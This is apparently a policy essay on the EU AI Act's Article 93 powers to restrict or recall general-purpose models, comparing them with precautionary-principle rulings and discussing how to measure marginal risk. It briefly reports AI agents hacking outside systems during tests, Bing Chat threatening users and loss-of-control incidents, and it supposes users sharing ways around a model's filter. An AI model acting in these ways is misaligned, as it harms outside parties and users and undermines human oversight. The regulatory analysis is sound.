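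A company might commit to offer its model only to vetted users until independent testers have failed for a month to get around the model's filter. If a narrower release counts as a way to mitigate a risk, the Commission could obtain a restriction like this without completing an evaluation or proving a breach, and the company would avoid a formal finding against it. This makes commitments a likely route to the first restriction of a model in the EU, although the public might learn little about the evidence behind it.

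The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are less clear. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case when a provider does so. But Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure "requested under Article 93", and the provider offered this measure itself. The Commission might argue that breaking a binding commitment infringes the Act in its own right, or it might have to make a new request first.

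### What Article 93 lets the Commission request

If no settlement is possible, the Commission can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 lists the duties of every provider of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk.

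If our company fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can fine it for infringing the Act, but point (a) gives the Commission no power to request that the company comply with Article 55. Point (b) does not help much, since an incident report is hardly a measure to mitigate a risk. The omission of Article 55 from point (a) may be a drafting error, or the legislators may have wanted requests about safety to be based on tests of the model instead of paperwork. Neither the article nor its recital explains the omission.

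Point (b) covers measures to mitigate a risk and sets the most demanding standard. The AI Office must have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission doesn't have to prove that the risk is real, but "substantiated" means it must point to something its evaluation found, so a forecast that models of this size tend to be dangerous would not be enough. The Commission would probably meet this standard if its testers got past the company's filter in an afternoon and the model then helped a novice to make a known pathogen, even if nobody outside the test had tried.

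Point (c) lets the Commission request that the provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It has no condition of its own, and the Commission could read it in at least three ways.

Read literally, point (c) requires only that a request be "necessary and appropriate", because the legislators wrote an evidence test into point (b) but not into point (c). The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal without having evaluated the model, even if the model were outside the systemic-risk category. This is strange, because the Commission would need an evaluation to ask for a better filter but not to ask for a recall. A practical argument for this reading is that if every restriction required an evaluation, a provider could block a restriction by refusing access to its model and risking a fine.

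Recital 164, which appears in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations". On this compliance reading, the Commission must show that the provider has breached a duty, which could be one under Article 55. That would fill part of the gap in point (a). The weakness of this reading is that recitals help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition that the article lacks.

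On a last-resort reading, a recall is not "necessary" if a milder measure would work, so the Commission should have at least the evidence that point (b) requires and should explain why mitigation is not enough. Christoph describes the powers roughly this way, as an escalating sequence in which restriction is for "the most extreme case". But this reading reads into point (c) words that the legislators left out.

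The Commission probably does not always need an evaluation, as the literal reading implies. But a measure must be necessary for some purpose, and the recital suggests only two: making a provider comply and dealing with an identified systemic risk. A court would therefore most likely expect the Commission to show a breach or a specific risk, and to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. How much proof the court would require depends partly on past EU rulings about precaution. None of these readings requires the model to have already hurt someone.

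### What a "request" amounts to

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider act, which sounds optional and is weaker than the powers of national authorities. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares it with the rules for AI systems, under which a national authority must itself take measures "to prohibit or restrict" a system if its operator does not correct a problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarizes the Commission's position: "Coercion, therefore, is not a Commission power, but compulsion is." National authorities have to be involved if physical enforcement on a member state's territory is necessary.

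The compulsion comes from fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

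The maximum fine in each case is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. The €15 million is the higher amount only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

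Whether a fine is enough to make a company withdraw a model depends on how much profit the company makes from it. For example, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €600 million. If €4 billion of its turnover comes from EU products that depend on the model, the maximum fine equals 15% of those sales. If its profit margin on them is above 15%, the company would lose more by leaving the EU market for a year than by paying a single maximum fine.

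The Commission could presumably fine a company again if it kept refusing, but the Act does not explain how. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company fails to comply, but it does not state when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. Uuk pointed out that the EU's two main laws on digital platforms do regulate such payments and asked the Commission to fill the gap. The time limits in the final Implementing Regulation cover the payments, but the regulation does not specify grounds or amounts.

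Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to respond, and CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The final text sets a minimum of 21 days and keeps the 50-page limit. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent official to oversee the procedure, as in competition cases, but the Commission adopted neither. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

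These steps protect a provider from a fine after it has refused a request, but a provider also has rights before the Commission makes a request. Article 94 of the Act gives it the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, a general law on product checks. These include a hearing before an authority takes a measure, with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

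### The dispute over interim measures

An evaluation, a dialogue and a hearing can easily take months. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before formal proceedings begin, which may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first have made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. The matter must also be urgent because of "a risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

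Suppose a company launches a model, and a week later the AI Office learns that the company left an outside evaluator's worst results out of its Model Report and that users are sharing a way around the model's filter. The omission suggests a breach of Article 55, and the failed filter suggests a risk of serious damage. The Commission could order the company to stop offering the model in the EU, even if the Commission had not finished any tests of its own.

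The emergency power in Article 5(3) would not apply if a provider had met all its duties and a new danger then appeared. Its written conditions are therefore stricter than those for the ordinary power to request a recall. In practice the difference may be small, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is broad and the Commission could often argue that a provider with a dangerous model had breached it.

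CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no right to create this power. It said the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation provide such interim powers only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. It also said an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it, and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and give providers a hearing. BSA's response did not discuss interim measures.

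The Implementing Regulation cites two articles of the Act as its legal basis. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to set out detailed arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, and it is hard to describe as an arrangement for fining a provider, especially when the Commission may issue it only before those proceedings begin. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power to issue such an order.

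The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to request a restriction, so Article 5(3) only arranges how it does this urgently. But the regulation does not cite Article 93 as its basis, and it turns a request into an order. The Commission could also argue from competition law. In the *Camera Care* case of 1980, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could take interim measures although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise be ineffective. In that field, however, the Commission could already order companies to stop, whereas its final power under the AI Act is only to request. It is difficult to see how an implied temporary power could be stronger than the permanent one.

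EU legislators have usually granted such powers explicitly in legislation. The Digital Services Act has an article on interim measures, and the 2026 Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers, including on-site inspections and periodic penalty payments, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. CCIA Europe therefore seems to have the stronger argument about legal basis, and a provider that received an interim order would have good reason to contest it in court.

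Its complaint about hearings is weaker, because providers keep their rights under Article 94 whatever the Implementing Regulation says, and the exception for urgent cases would let the Commission act first and hear the provider soon afterwards.

The Future of Life Institute supported interim measures. Uuk argued that they follow from the precautionary principle and that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. But Uuk considered the power too narrow, and asked the Commission to state that the power covers models already on the market and to let it continue after formal proceedings open. The Commission currently loses this power, its fastest tool, when it opens proceedings, which Uuk called an "arbitrary constraint".

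The Commission accepted none of these proposals. The final Article 5(3) keeps the draft wording quoted in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. It probably covers models already on sale anyway, since "made available" normally includes continuing supply as well as a first release.

Another weakness, which the consultation responses do not raise, is that Article 101 does not list ignoring an interim order among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to fine the provider for the underlying breach, or argue that the order counts as a measure requested under Article 93. So even if the courts upheld Article 5(3), a provider might face no separate penalty for ignoring an order.

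### What the Commission has used so far

In August 2026, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 providers. This was the first use of its new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

On 11 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside systems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier's wording is a little stronger than Article 93, under which the Commission requests these measures and the provider carries them out.

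The Commission does not appear to have requested a restriction, withdrawal or recall so far, or to have ordered an interim measure. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported only information requests as of 21 September. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement, and the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing both companies' models since September, according to Cornelißen, but these tests do not seem to be an Article 92 evaluation.

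Even a successful recall might achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had fixed the problem, or that it had shut the model down and was using another. The Commission's rule about pre-training runs would prevent a provider from escaping a recall by renaming the model, but the provider could replace it with one from a new run, and the Commission would have to assemble its evidence again.

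## The view that foreseeable risk is enough

Article 93 lets the Commission act before a model has harmed anyone, but the Commission could choose to wait. People who want it to act early argue that harm from a model may spread faster than a regulator can respond, that some harm is permanent, and that requiring proof of harm gives companies a reason not to look for it. They also argue that EU law already allows authorities to act on incomplete evidence, under the precautionary principle.

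### Why its supporters do not want to wait

In defending interim measures, Uuk stressed how fast a model's failures can spread. Suppose that 100 people know a way around a model's safety filter and that their number doubles every week. After two weeks, about the minimum time a provider normally gets to respond before the Commission requests a measure, 400 people know it. After twelve weeks, which would be quick for an evaluation and a hearing, about 410,000 people do. Real growth would be less regular and would eventually slow, but a regulator that waits for an injury may start work very late.

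But Uuk was writing about "non-compliant" models, and interim measures require signs of a breach. The point about speed therefore supports moving quickly against a provider that seems to have broken the rules. The case for restricting a model whose provider has followed the rules must rest on the size of the possible harm.

Even a small probability of harm can justify a costly restriction if the worst outcome is very large and permanent. Suppose keeping a model off the market for three months would cost its provider and customers €300 million, and testers think there is a 1% chance that the model would contribute, during those months, to an attack that causes €50 billion in damage. The expected damage is €500 million, so the restriction is worth its cost if it would prevent the attack. In 99 cases out of 100, the attack would not have happened anyway, and the restriction would look like a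 mistake in hindsight. But if the probability is 0.5%, the expected damage is only €250 million, less than the restriction costs, and nobody can currently measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell 1% from 0.5%.

A clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 63% of the time (0.95^9 ≈ 0.63). The record therefore barely distinguishes a safe shuttle from one that fails on average once in twenty flights. The same is true of a model that has been on sale for nine months without contributing to an attack.

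Casper and colleagues also doubt that regulators will get better evidence by waiting. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Companies that would have to obey new rules also carry out or fund much of the research, and they may avoid writing down what they know. Lawyers commonly advise them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can be used against them in court, which gives companies a "perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers".

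Letting the Commission act on foreseeable risk can also discourage companies from testing. If the Commission may restrict a model because of a worrying test result, a company that runs no tests gives it less to act on. If only actual harm counted, the company could test more freely, although it would have a reason not to keep records that might link its model to an injury. So the power to act on foreseeable risk encourages companies to look for danger only if they also have a duty to test and an authority can run its own tests. The Act provides for both, at least for models with systemic risk.

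*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* mainly argues for rules that produce evidence. It distinguishes "process" regulation, which governs how developers work (for instance by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents), from "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. It argues that a lack of scientific understanding is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, but concedes that the same lack can be a "legitimate (but not necessarily decisive)" argument for delaying substantive rules.

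A recall is clearly substantive, so the paper gives strong support to the Act's testing and reporting duties and to the Commission's powers to investigate, but much weaker support to a recall on thin evidence. The EU already has most of what the paper recommends. In February 2025 the paper rated nine of its 15 evidence-seeking policies as fully in place in the EU and five as partly in place, a better result than for any of the six countries it also examined.

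Some proponents of this view compare demands for more evidence about AI with the tactics of the tobacco industry, and quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers had already linked smokers' deaths to smoking by the mid-1960s, so the industry was denying harm that had happened.

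Their example of the ozone layer fits better, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look. The United States banned CFCs, the chemicals responsible, from most aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the hole over Antarctica. But regulators had a specific chemical mechanism as evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test that shows what a particular model can do, together with a plausible account of how someone could use it to cause harm.

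### What the precautionary principle permits

The EU Treaties mention the precautionary principle only in relation to environmental policy, but the EU's courts also apply it to health. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the principle played a key role in the environmental, health and safety rules that first brought the concept of risk into EU law.

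The Commission explained how it would use the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000. The principle applies only after a possible harm has been identified and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has left the risk uncertain. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with measures against similar risks, and open to revision when better evidence arrives. The authority should also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting.

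The EU's general food law of 2002 contains a similar rule, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Fidenato and Others* (2017). It allows provisional measures when an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" but "scientific uncertainty persists". The measures may restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authority must review them within a reasonable time.

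This last condition comes from proportionality, a general principle that applies to all EU measures. A measure must be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary, and impose no burdens that are excessive compared with that aim.

Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act's rules for AI systems as a balance in which the severity of a possible harm comes first, but the system's legitimate purposes and the burden of regulation also count. If courts treated general-purpose models the same way, a small chance of mass casualties would probably matter more than a larger chance of minor fraud. The Commission would still have to consider what people would lose without the model.

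### Acting against the advice of scientists

The leading case on precaution and health is *Pfizer*, which the Court of First Instance (now called the General Court) decided in September 2002. For many years farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council was concerned that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs and pass the resistance on to people, leaving doctors unable to use these drugs against dangerous infections.

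Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the evidence the authorities had. A Danish veterinary laboratory had warned that resistance could spread to people, but acknowledged no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use drugs of this family. In July 1998 the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban, and that nobody could assess the risk fully without figures on how much resistance was passing from animals to people. A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. The World Health Organization and other expert bodies, however, had recommended that farmers stop using antibiotics in this way.

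The court upheld the ban. It held that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence and did not have to wait for people to fall ill, since that would defeat the purpose of the principle. The court also gave weight to the permanence of resistance, which it called "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". It accepted that the authorities could protect drugs that doctors still rarely used, because doctors might need them later.

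But the court also set limits. A preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and there must be some probability that the harm will occur. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority cannot aim for "zero risk" either. It must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. Unless it has an equivalent scientific basis, it must also consult the competent scientific committee, even if the legislation does not mention this. It may then depart from the committee's opinion, because elected and accountable institutions have to decide how much risk society should accept, but the scientific level of its reasons must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion.

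In the parallel *Alpharma* case, decided the same day, the authorities had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking the committee about it. The court allowed this because the authorities already had enough scientific knowledge about similar antibiotics and could treat the whole class alike.

Some scholars consider these rulings too generous to the authorities. *Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance* criticises the court for applying its own requirements leniently, including the requirement of a thorough risk assessment. This criticism seems reasonable for the court's treatment of the rat study. The court found that the committee's brief reply was not a proper scientific opinion, and that the officials who had examined the study were not independent and had not published their analysis. It then excused the missing opinion because the authorities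 already knew enough to interpret the study. An authority that relies on *Pfizer* can therefore expect a sympathetic court, but would be unwise to count on the same exception.

### Acting before the research is complete

*Bayer CropScience* concerned neonicotinoids, a family of pesticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. The EU had approved them, but in 2008 and 2009 misuse killed honeybee colonies in several countries. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether authorised use was also dangerous.

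In March 2012 two studies in *Science* concluded that normal levels of neonicotinoids could considerably affect the survival of bee colonies. According to the General Court in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found that the tests had used higher concentrations than bees usually encounter in nectar, and called for more research. In January 2013, after a further review, EFSA identified high acute risks to bees from dust during sowing and from residues in nectar and pollen. It also listed many gaps in the data, including on the long-term survival of colonies.

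In May 2013, while those gaps remained, the Commission banned many uses of three neonicotinoids, including seed treatment on about 100 crops, with exceptions such as greenhouses. Bayer challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021).

The court accepted that more time would have produced a better assessment, and that haste might leave the Commission unable to rule out risks that did not exist. But it held that the Commission could still put speed first. The Commission did not have to obtain an "exhaustive" assessment or postpone the ban while new studies were under way, and Bayer had no right to a delay so that it could fill the gaps with its own studies. The court also held that the Commission did not need stronger proof just because the pesticides were already approved.

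The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the pesticides still met the conditions for approval. Once it had that evidence, Bayer had to show that the pesticides still met them.

Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) quotes a Bayer spokesperson as saying that the ruling seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals "upon the slightest evidence". This is largely true of starting a review, which the pesticide law allows the Commission to do at any time, but a ban needs the solid and convincing evidence that the court described. The AI Act has a similar difference between the grounds for testing a model and the grounds for requesting changes to it.

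### When a law sets its own threshold

The authority lost in *Fidenato*. In 1998 the Commission had authorised MON 810, a genetically modified maize, after a scientific committee found no reason to expect harm to health or the environment. In April 2013 the Italian government sent the Commission studies by two Italian research institutes and asked it to ban cultivation as an emergency measure. The Commission saw no urgency but asked EFSA to examine the studies. Italy banned the maize by decree in July, before EFSA had answered. In September EFSA reported that the studies contained no new scientific evidence to justify the ban.

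Giorgio Fidenato and two others planted the maize anyway, and Italy prosecuted them. The Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the precautionary principle alone could justify an emergency ban.

The Court of Justice held that it could not, because the law on genetically modified food allows emergency measures only where it is "evident" that an authorised product is likely to pose a serious risk. The Court said the precautionary principle may help to interpret this condition but cannot relax it. It required new evidence from reliable scientific data and a risk assessment as complete as possible in the circumstances. General food law requires only a possibility of harm, but it also covers foods that never needed approval, whereas scientists had fully assessed this maize before it went on sale.

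The ruling may not apply in the same way in other fields. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains it mainly by the division of power between the EU and its member states, which leaves a national government little room to judge the risk of a crop for itself once the EU has authorised it. Article 93 gives its powers to the Commission, so this concern hardly arises there.

The court's press release, *Member States may not adopt emergency measures regarding genetically modified food* (2017), says that neither the Commission nor the member states may adopt emergency measures when the risk is not evident. The judgment is more cautious and holds only that the Commission "is not required" to adopt them in that situation. But it would be odd for a condition written into the law to bind Italy and not the Commission.

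An earlier case about medicines also suggests that such conditions bind the Commission. In *Artegodan* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled Commission decisions that withdrew several medicines from the market, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to adopt those decisions. According to the press release *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00*, the court added that the decisions would have failed anyway because the legal condition for withdrawal was not met.

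### Applying the cases to Article 93

No court has ruled on Article 93, so any conclusion about it is inferred from cases about feed, crops and pesticides. The wording of the different laws is a first indication of how strict a court might be.

| Product | What must exist before the authority restricts it | Must an authority approve the product before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Food in general | "the possibility of harmful effects on health" | Usually not |
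| Seeds treated with authorised pesticides | "substantial concerns" that a "serious risk" is likely | Yes (the pesticide) |
| Authorised genetically modified food | it is "evident" that a "serious risk" is likely | Yes |
| Model with systemic risk, Article 93(1)(b) | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | No |

The threshold in point (b), for measures that reduce a risk, is closest to the one for treated seeds. A concern can be serious and substantiated without the danger being evident, so the Commission would probably need less evidence than Italy did in *Fidenato*. But the legislators set a threshold and required an evaluation of the model first. If the reasoning in *Fidenato* applies, the Commission could not skip the evaluation by invoking precaution.

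Point (c), which covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, has no evidence threshold that the precautionary principle could lower. A court would probably interpret its requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" in line with *Pfizer* and *Bayer*. The Commission would then need a scientific assessment, a risk that is more than hypothetical, and a proportionate measure. The assessment might come from a source other than the AI Office's own evaluation, such as the provider's test results together with independent research.

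Suppose, for example, the AI Office's testers get past the filter on the company's 400-billion-parameter model. They then run a trial in which novices with access to the model complete somewhat more steps of a laboratory procedure than novices without it, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. The Scientific Panel advises that the evidence is too weak to justify a restriction.

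The Commission could probably still act, as the Council did in *Pfizer*, but it would have to answer the panel's reasoning in comparable scientific detail. It might explain, for instance, why a small trial could easily miss a real effect and why such an effect would have grave consequences. The Commission would not have to wait for the company to run a larger trial. But if the Commission relied only on the model's size and a general worry about pathogens, a court would probably call the risk hypothetical.

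Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the Scientific Panel, but *Pfizer* gives it a good reason to do so. The court in that case wanted advice of "excellence, independence and transparency". The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a court might give less weight to an unpublished test by the Office's staff than to one by the outside experts the Commission can appoint.

The Commission might also try to save time by reasoning from one model to another, as the authorities did with antibiotics in *Alpharma*. If testers had shown that one company's model helps novices with a dangerous procedure, the Commission might infer that a rival's model with the same scores on biology tests would help them too. This argument seems weaker for models than for antibiotics. Two models with equal knowledge can have very different safeguards, and testing the second model would usually be feasible.

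The burden of proof is the biggest difference between the pesticide case and the AI Act. Pesticide law requires a producer to show that its substance meets the conditions for approval, so Bayer had to prove its products safe. A general-purpose model needs no approval, and Article 93 does not require its provider to prove that it is safe. The Commission would therefore probably bear more of the burden than it did against Bayer.

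On the other hand, the court in *Fidenato* was strict partly because scientists had already assessed the maize in full. No public authority checks a model before its release, so a court has less reason to presume it is safe. These two differences support opposite conclusions, and it is hard to say which would matter more to a court.

Proportionality would probably limit which measure the Commission chooses more than when it acts. In the cases the authorities won, they had tailored their bans. The Council left four other antibiotics on the market, and the Commission allowed neonicotinoids in greenhouses. For our company, a court would expect the Commission to consider a better filter first, then access for vetted users only, and a recall if neither would work. The court would probably also expect the Commission to review a restriction that rests on uncertain evidence, even though Article 93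 sets no date for a review.

The precedents apply most easily to risks to health, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. They are less useful for voter manipulation or loss of control over a model, where scientists have no settled methods for assessing the risk and courts have no comparable rulings.

Pfizer waited almost four years for its judgment, and the courts refused to suspend the ban in the meantime. Bayer's products also remained restricted, and in 2018 the Commission tightened the rules further. But in a dispute under Article 93, a provider that refused the Commission's request could keep its model on sale while it contested the fine.

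## The view that restrictions should wait for demonstrated harm

Critics of early restrictions often say that regulators should rely on evidence instead of speculation, but they mean different things by it. A regulator might have to prove that a model has already harmed someone. It might have to measure the model's marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people could already do without it. Or it might have to prove that the provider broke the law. A case can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two:

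| Situation | Has harm occurred? | Has anyone measured a marginal risk? | Is there a proven breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a large trial, a model helps novices with a dangerous procedure far more than existing tools do. Nobody has misused it, and its provider has followed every rule. | No | Yes | No |
| A provider hides an evaluator's worst results from the AI Office. Nobody knows yet whether the model is dangerous. | No | No | Yes |
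| Fraudsters use a model to write messages that they could have written just as easily themselves. | Yes | No | No |

### Who asks for what

Hardly anyone seems to think that a restriction must always wait until someone has been harmed. Some opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, came close. As Casper and colleagues recount, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" such as mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". But laboratory tests also provide empirical evidence, so someone could hold either position and still support restrictions before anyone is harmed.

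Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are probably the best-known academic critics of restricting models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how people and organisations use it. They explained in a later guide that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also published by the institute, argues that a government needs a stronger justification for acting on anticipated harm than on demonstrated harm, but adds that this "doesn't mean that precaution is never warranted".

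The concept of marginal risk has support among AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists heightened marginal risk among the features of dangers that call for special precautions. The Forum uses the concept to help companies set their own safeguards and does not propose it as a condition that regulators must meet.

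DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, came closest to proposing that authorities should intervene only when a company breaches the Act. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025) asked the EU to delete Article 82, which lets national authorities demand further measures when an AI system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. It argued that compliance should be enough for a company to sell a system throughout the EU. Its main concern was that member states would impose different requirements, but this hardly applies to general-purpose models, because only the Commission can use Article 93 to restrict them.

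Most other industry statements in Europe are about cost and legal certainty. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the Code of Practice would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", according to Euronews. CCIA Europe asked the Commission in *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025) to postpone the rules for general-purpose models because the Code and guidelines were not ready. In *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026), it wanted regulators' mandates to include promoting innovation. It did not ask for proof of harm in either paper.

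Some in the industry want governments to act early. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards.

### How to measure marginal risk

Marginal risk became a central idea in 2024, when governments were considering whether to restrict open-weight models. Kapoor, Narayanan, Rishi Bommasani and others proposed that anyone who warns of a danger from such models should first describe the existing risk and defences, then show what risk the models add and how easily society could defend against it. The group concluded that research at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

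Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether our company's 400-billion-parameter model helps novices with laboratory work. It recruits 300 people with no biology training and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. All of them attempt a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one.

| What the group may use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 5% |
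| Search engines and textbooks | 20% |
| Search engines, textbooks and the model | 26% |

The marginal risk is 6 percentage points (26 − 20). Comparing the last group with unaided novices gives a difference of 21 points, but 15 of those come from tools that anyone can already use.

Even that figure is uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the model might add as much as 18 points or nothing at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points, the AI Office would need about 770 people in each group. A regulator that needed a conclusive measurement before acting could therefore wait a long time, even for a harm that researchers can study in a laboratory.

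The trial also leaves out much of what an attacker would need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that help with information may not be enough, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. To convert 6 points into an expected number of attacks, the AI Office would have to estimate how many people would try and how many could obtain both.

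The choice of baseline can matter more than the test. Suppose a regulator tolerates up to 5 percentage points of marginal risk over the best model already on sale. Five successive models that each add 4 points would all pass, even though the success rate would double from 20% to 40%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids the problem, but the Forum warns that it could handicap a careful developer if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

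A similar problem arises when several companies sell equally capable models. If five models each raise novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, removing one would not lower the rate, because novices can use the other four. Each company could say that its model adds no risk, although the five together have doubled the success rate. A regulator can avoid this problem by assessing the five together and treating them alike.

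An earlier version of Meta's safety framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that this left it unclear whether a model would count if another model, or a small group of experts, could do the same. Under the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. If it would, Meta says it will deploy the model only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. So Meta does not wait for harm in its own decisions, although it objects to the EU's Code.

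### The arguments for waiting and the replies to them

Past alarms about information technology have often proved exaggerated. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce disinformation and spam. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan give older examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

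These cases are a good reason to distrust forecasts, but forecasts can also be too low. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". A regulator that had dismissed every warning would have been unprepared for these agents, even though it would have been right about GPT-2.

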